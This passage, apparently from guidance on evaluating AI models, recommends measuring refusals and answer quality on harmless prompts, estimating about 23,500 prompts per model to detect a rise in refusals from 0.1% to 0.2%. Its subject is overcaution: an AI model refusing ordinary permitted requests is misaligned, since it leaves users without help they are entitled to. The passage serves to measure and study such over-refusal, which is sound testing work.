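Finally, testers should measure refusals and answer quality on harmless requests. Detecting a rise in refusals from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless prompts per model, far fewer than most tests of rare harm need. The prompts should include ordinary requests as well as borderline ones, because a rise in refusals of borderline requests doesn't show how many ordinary users the change will affect.
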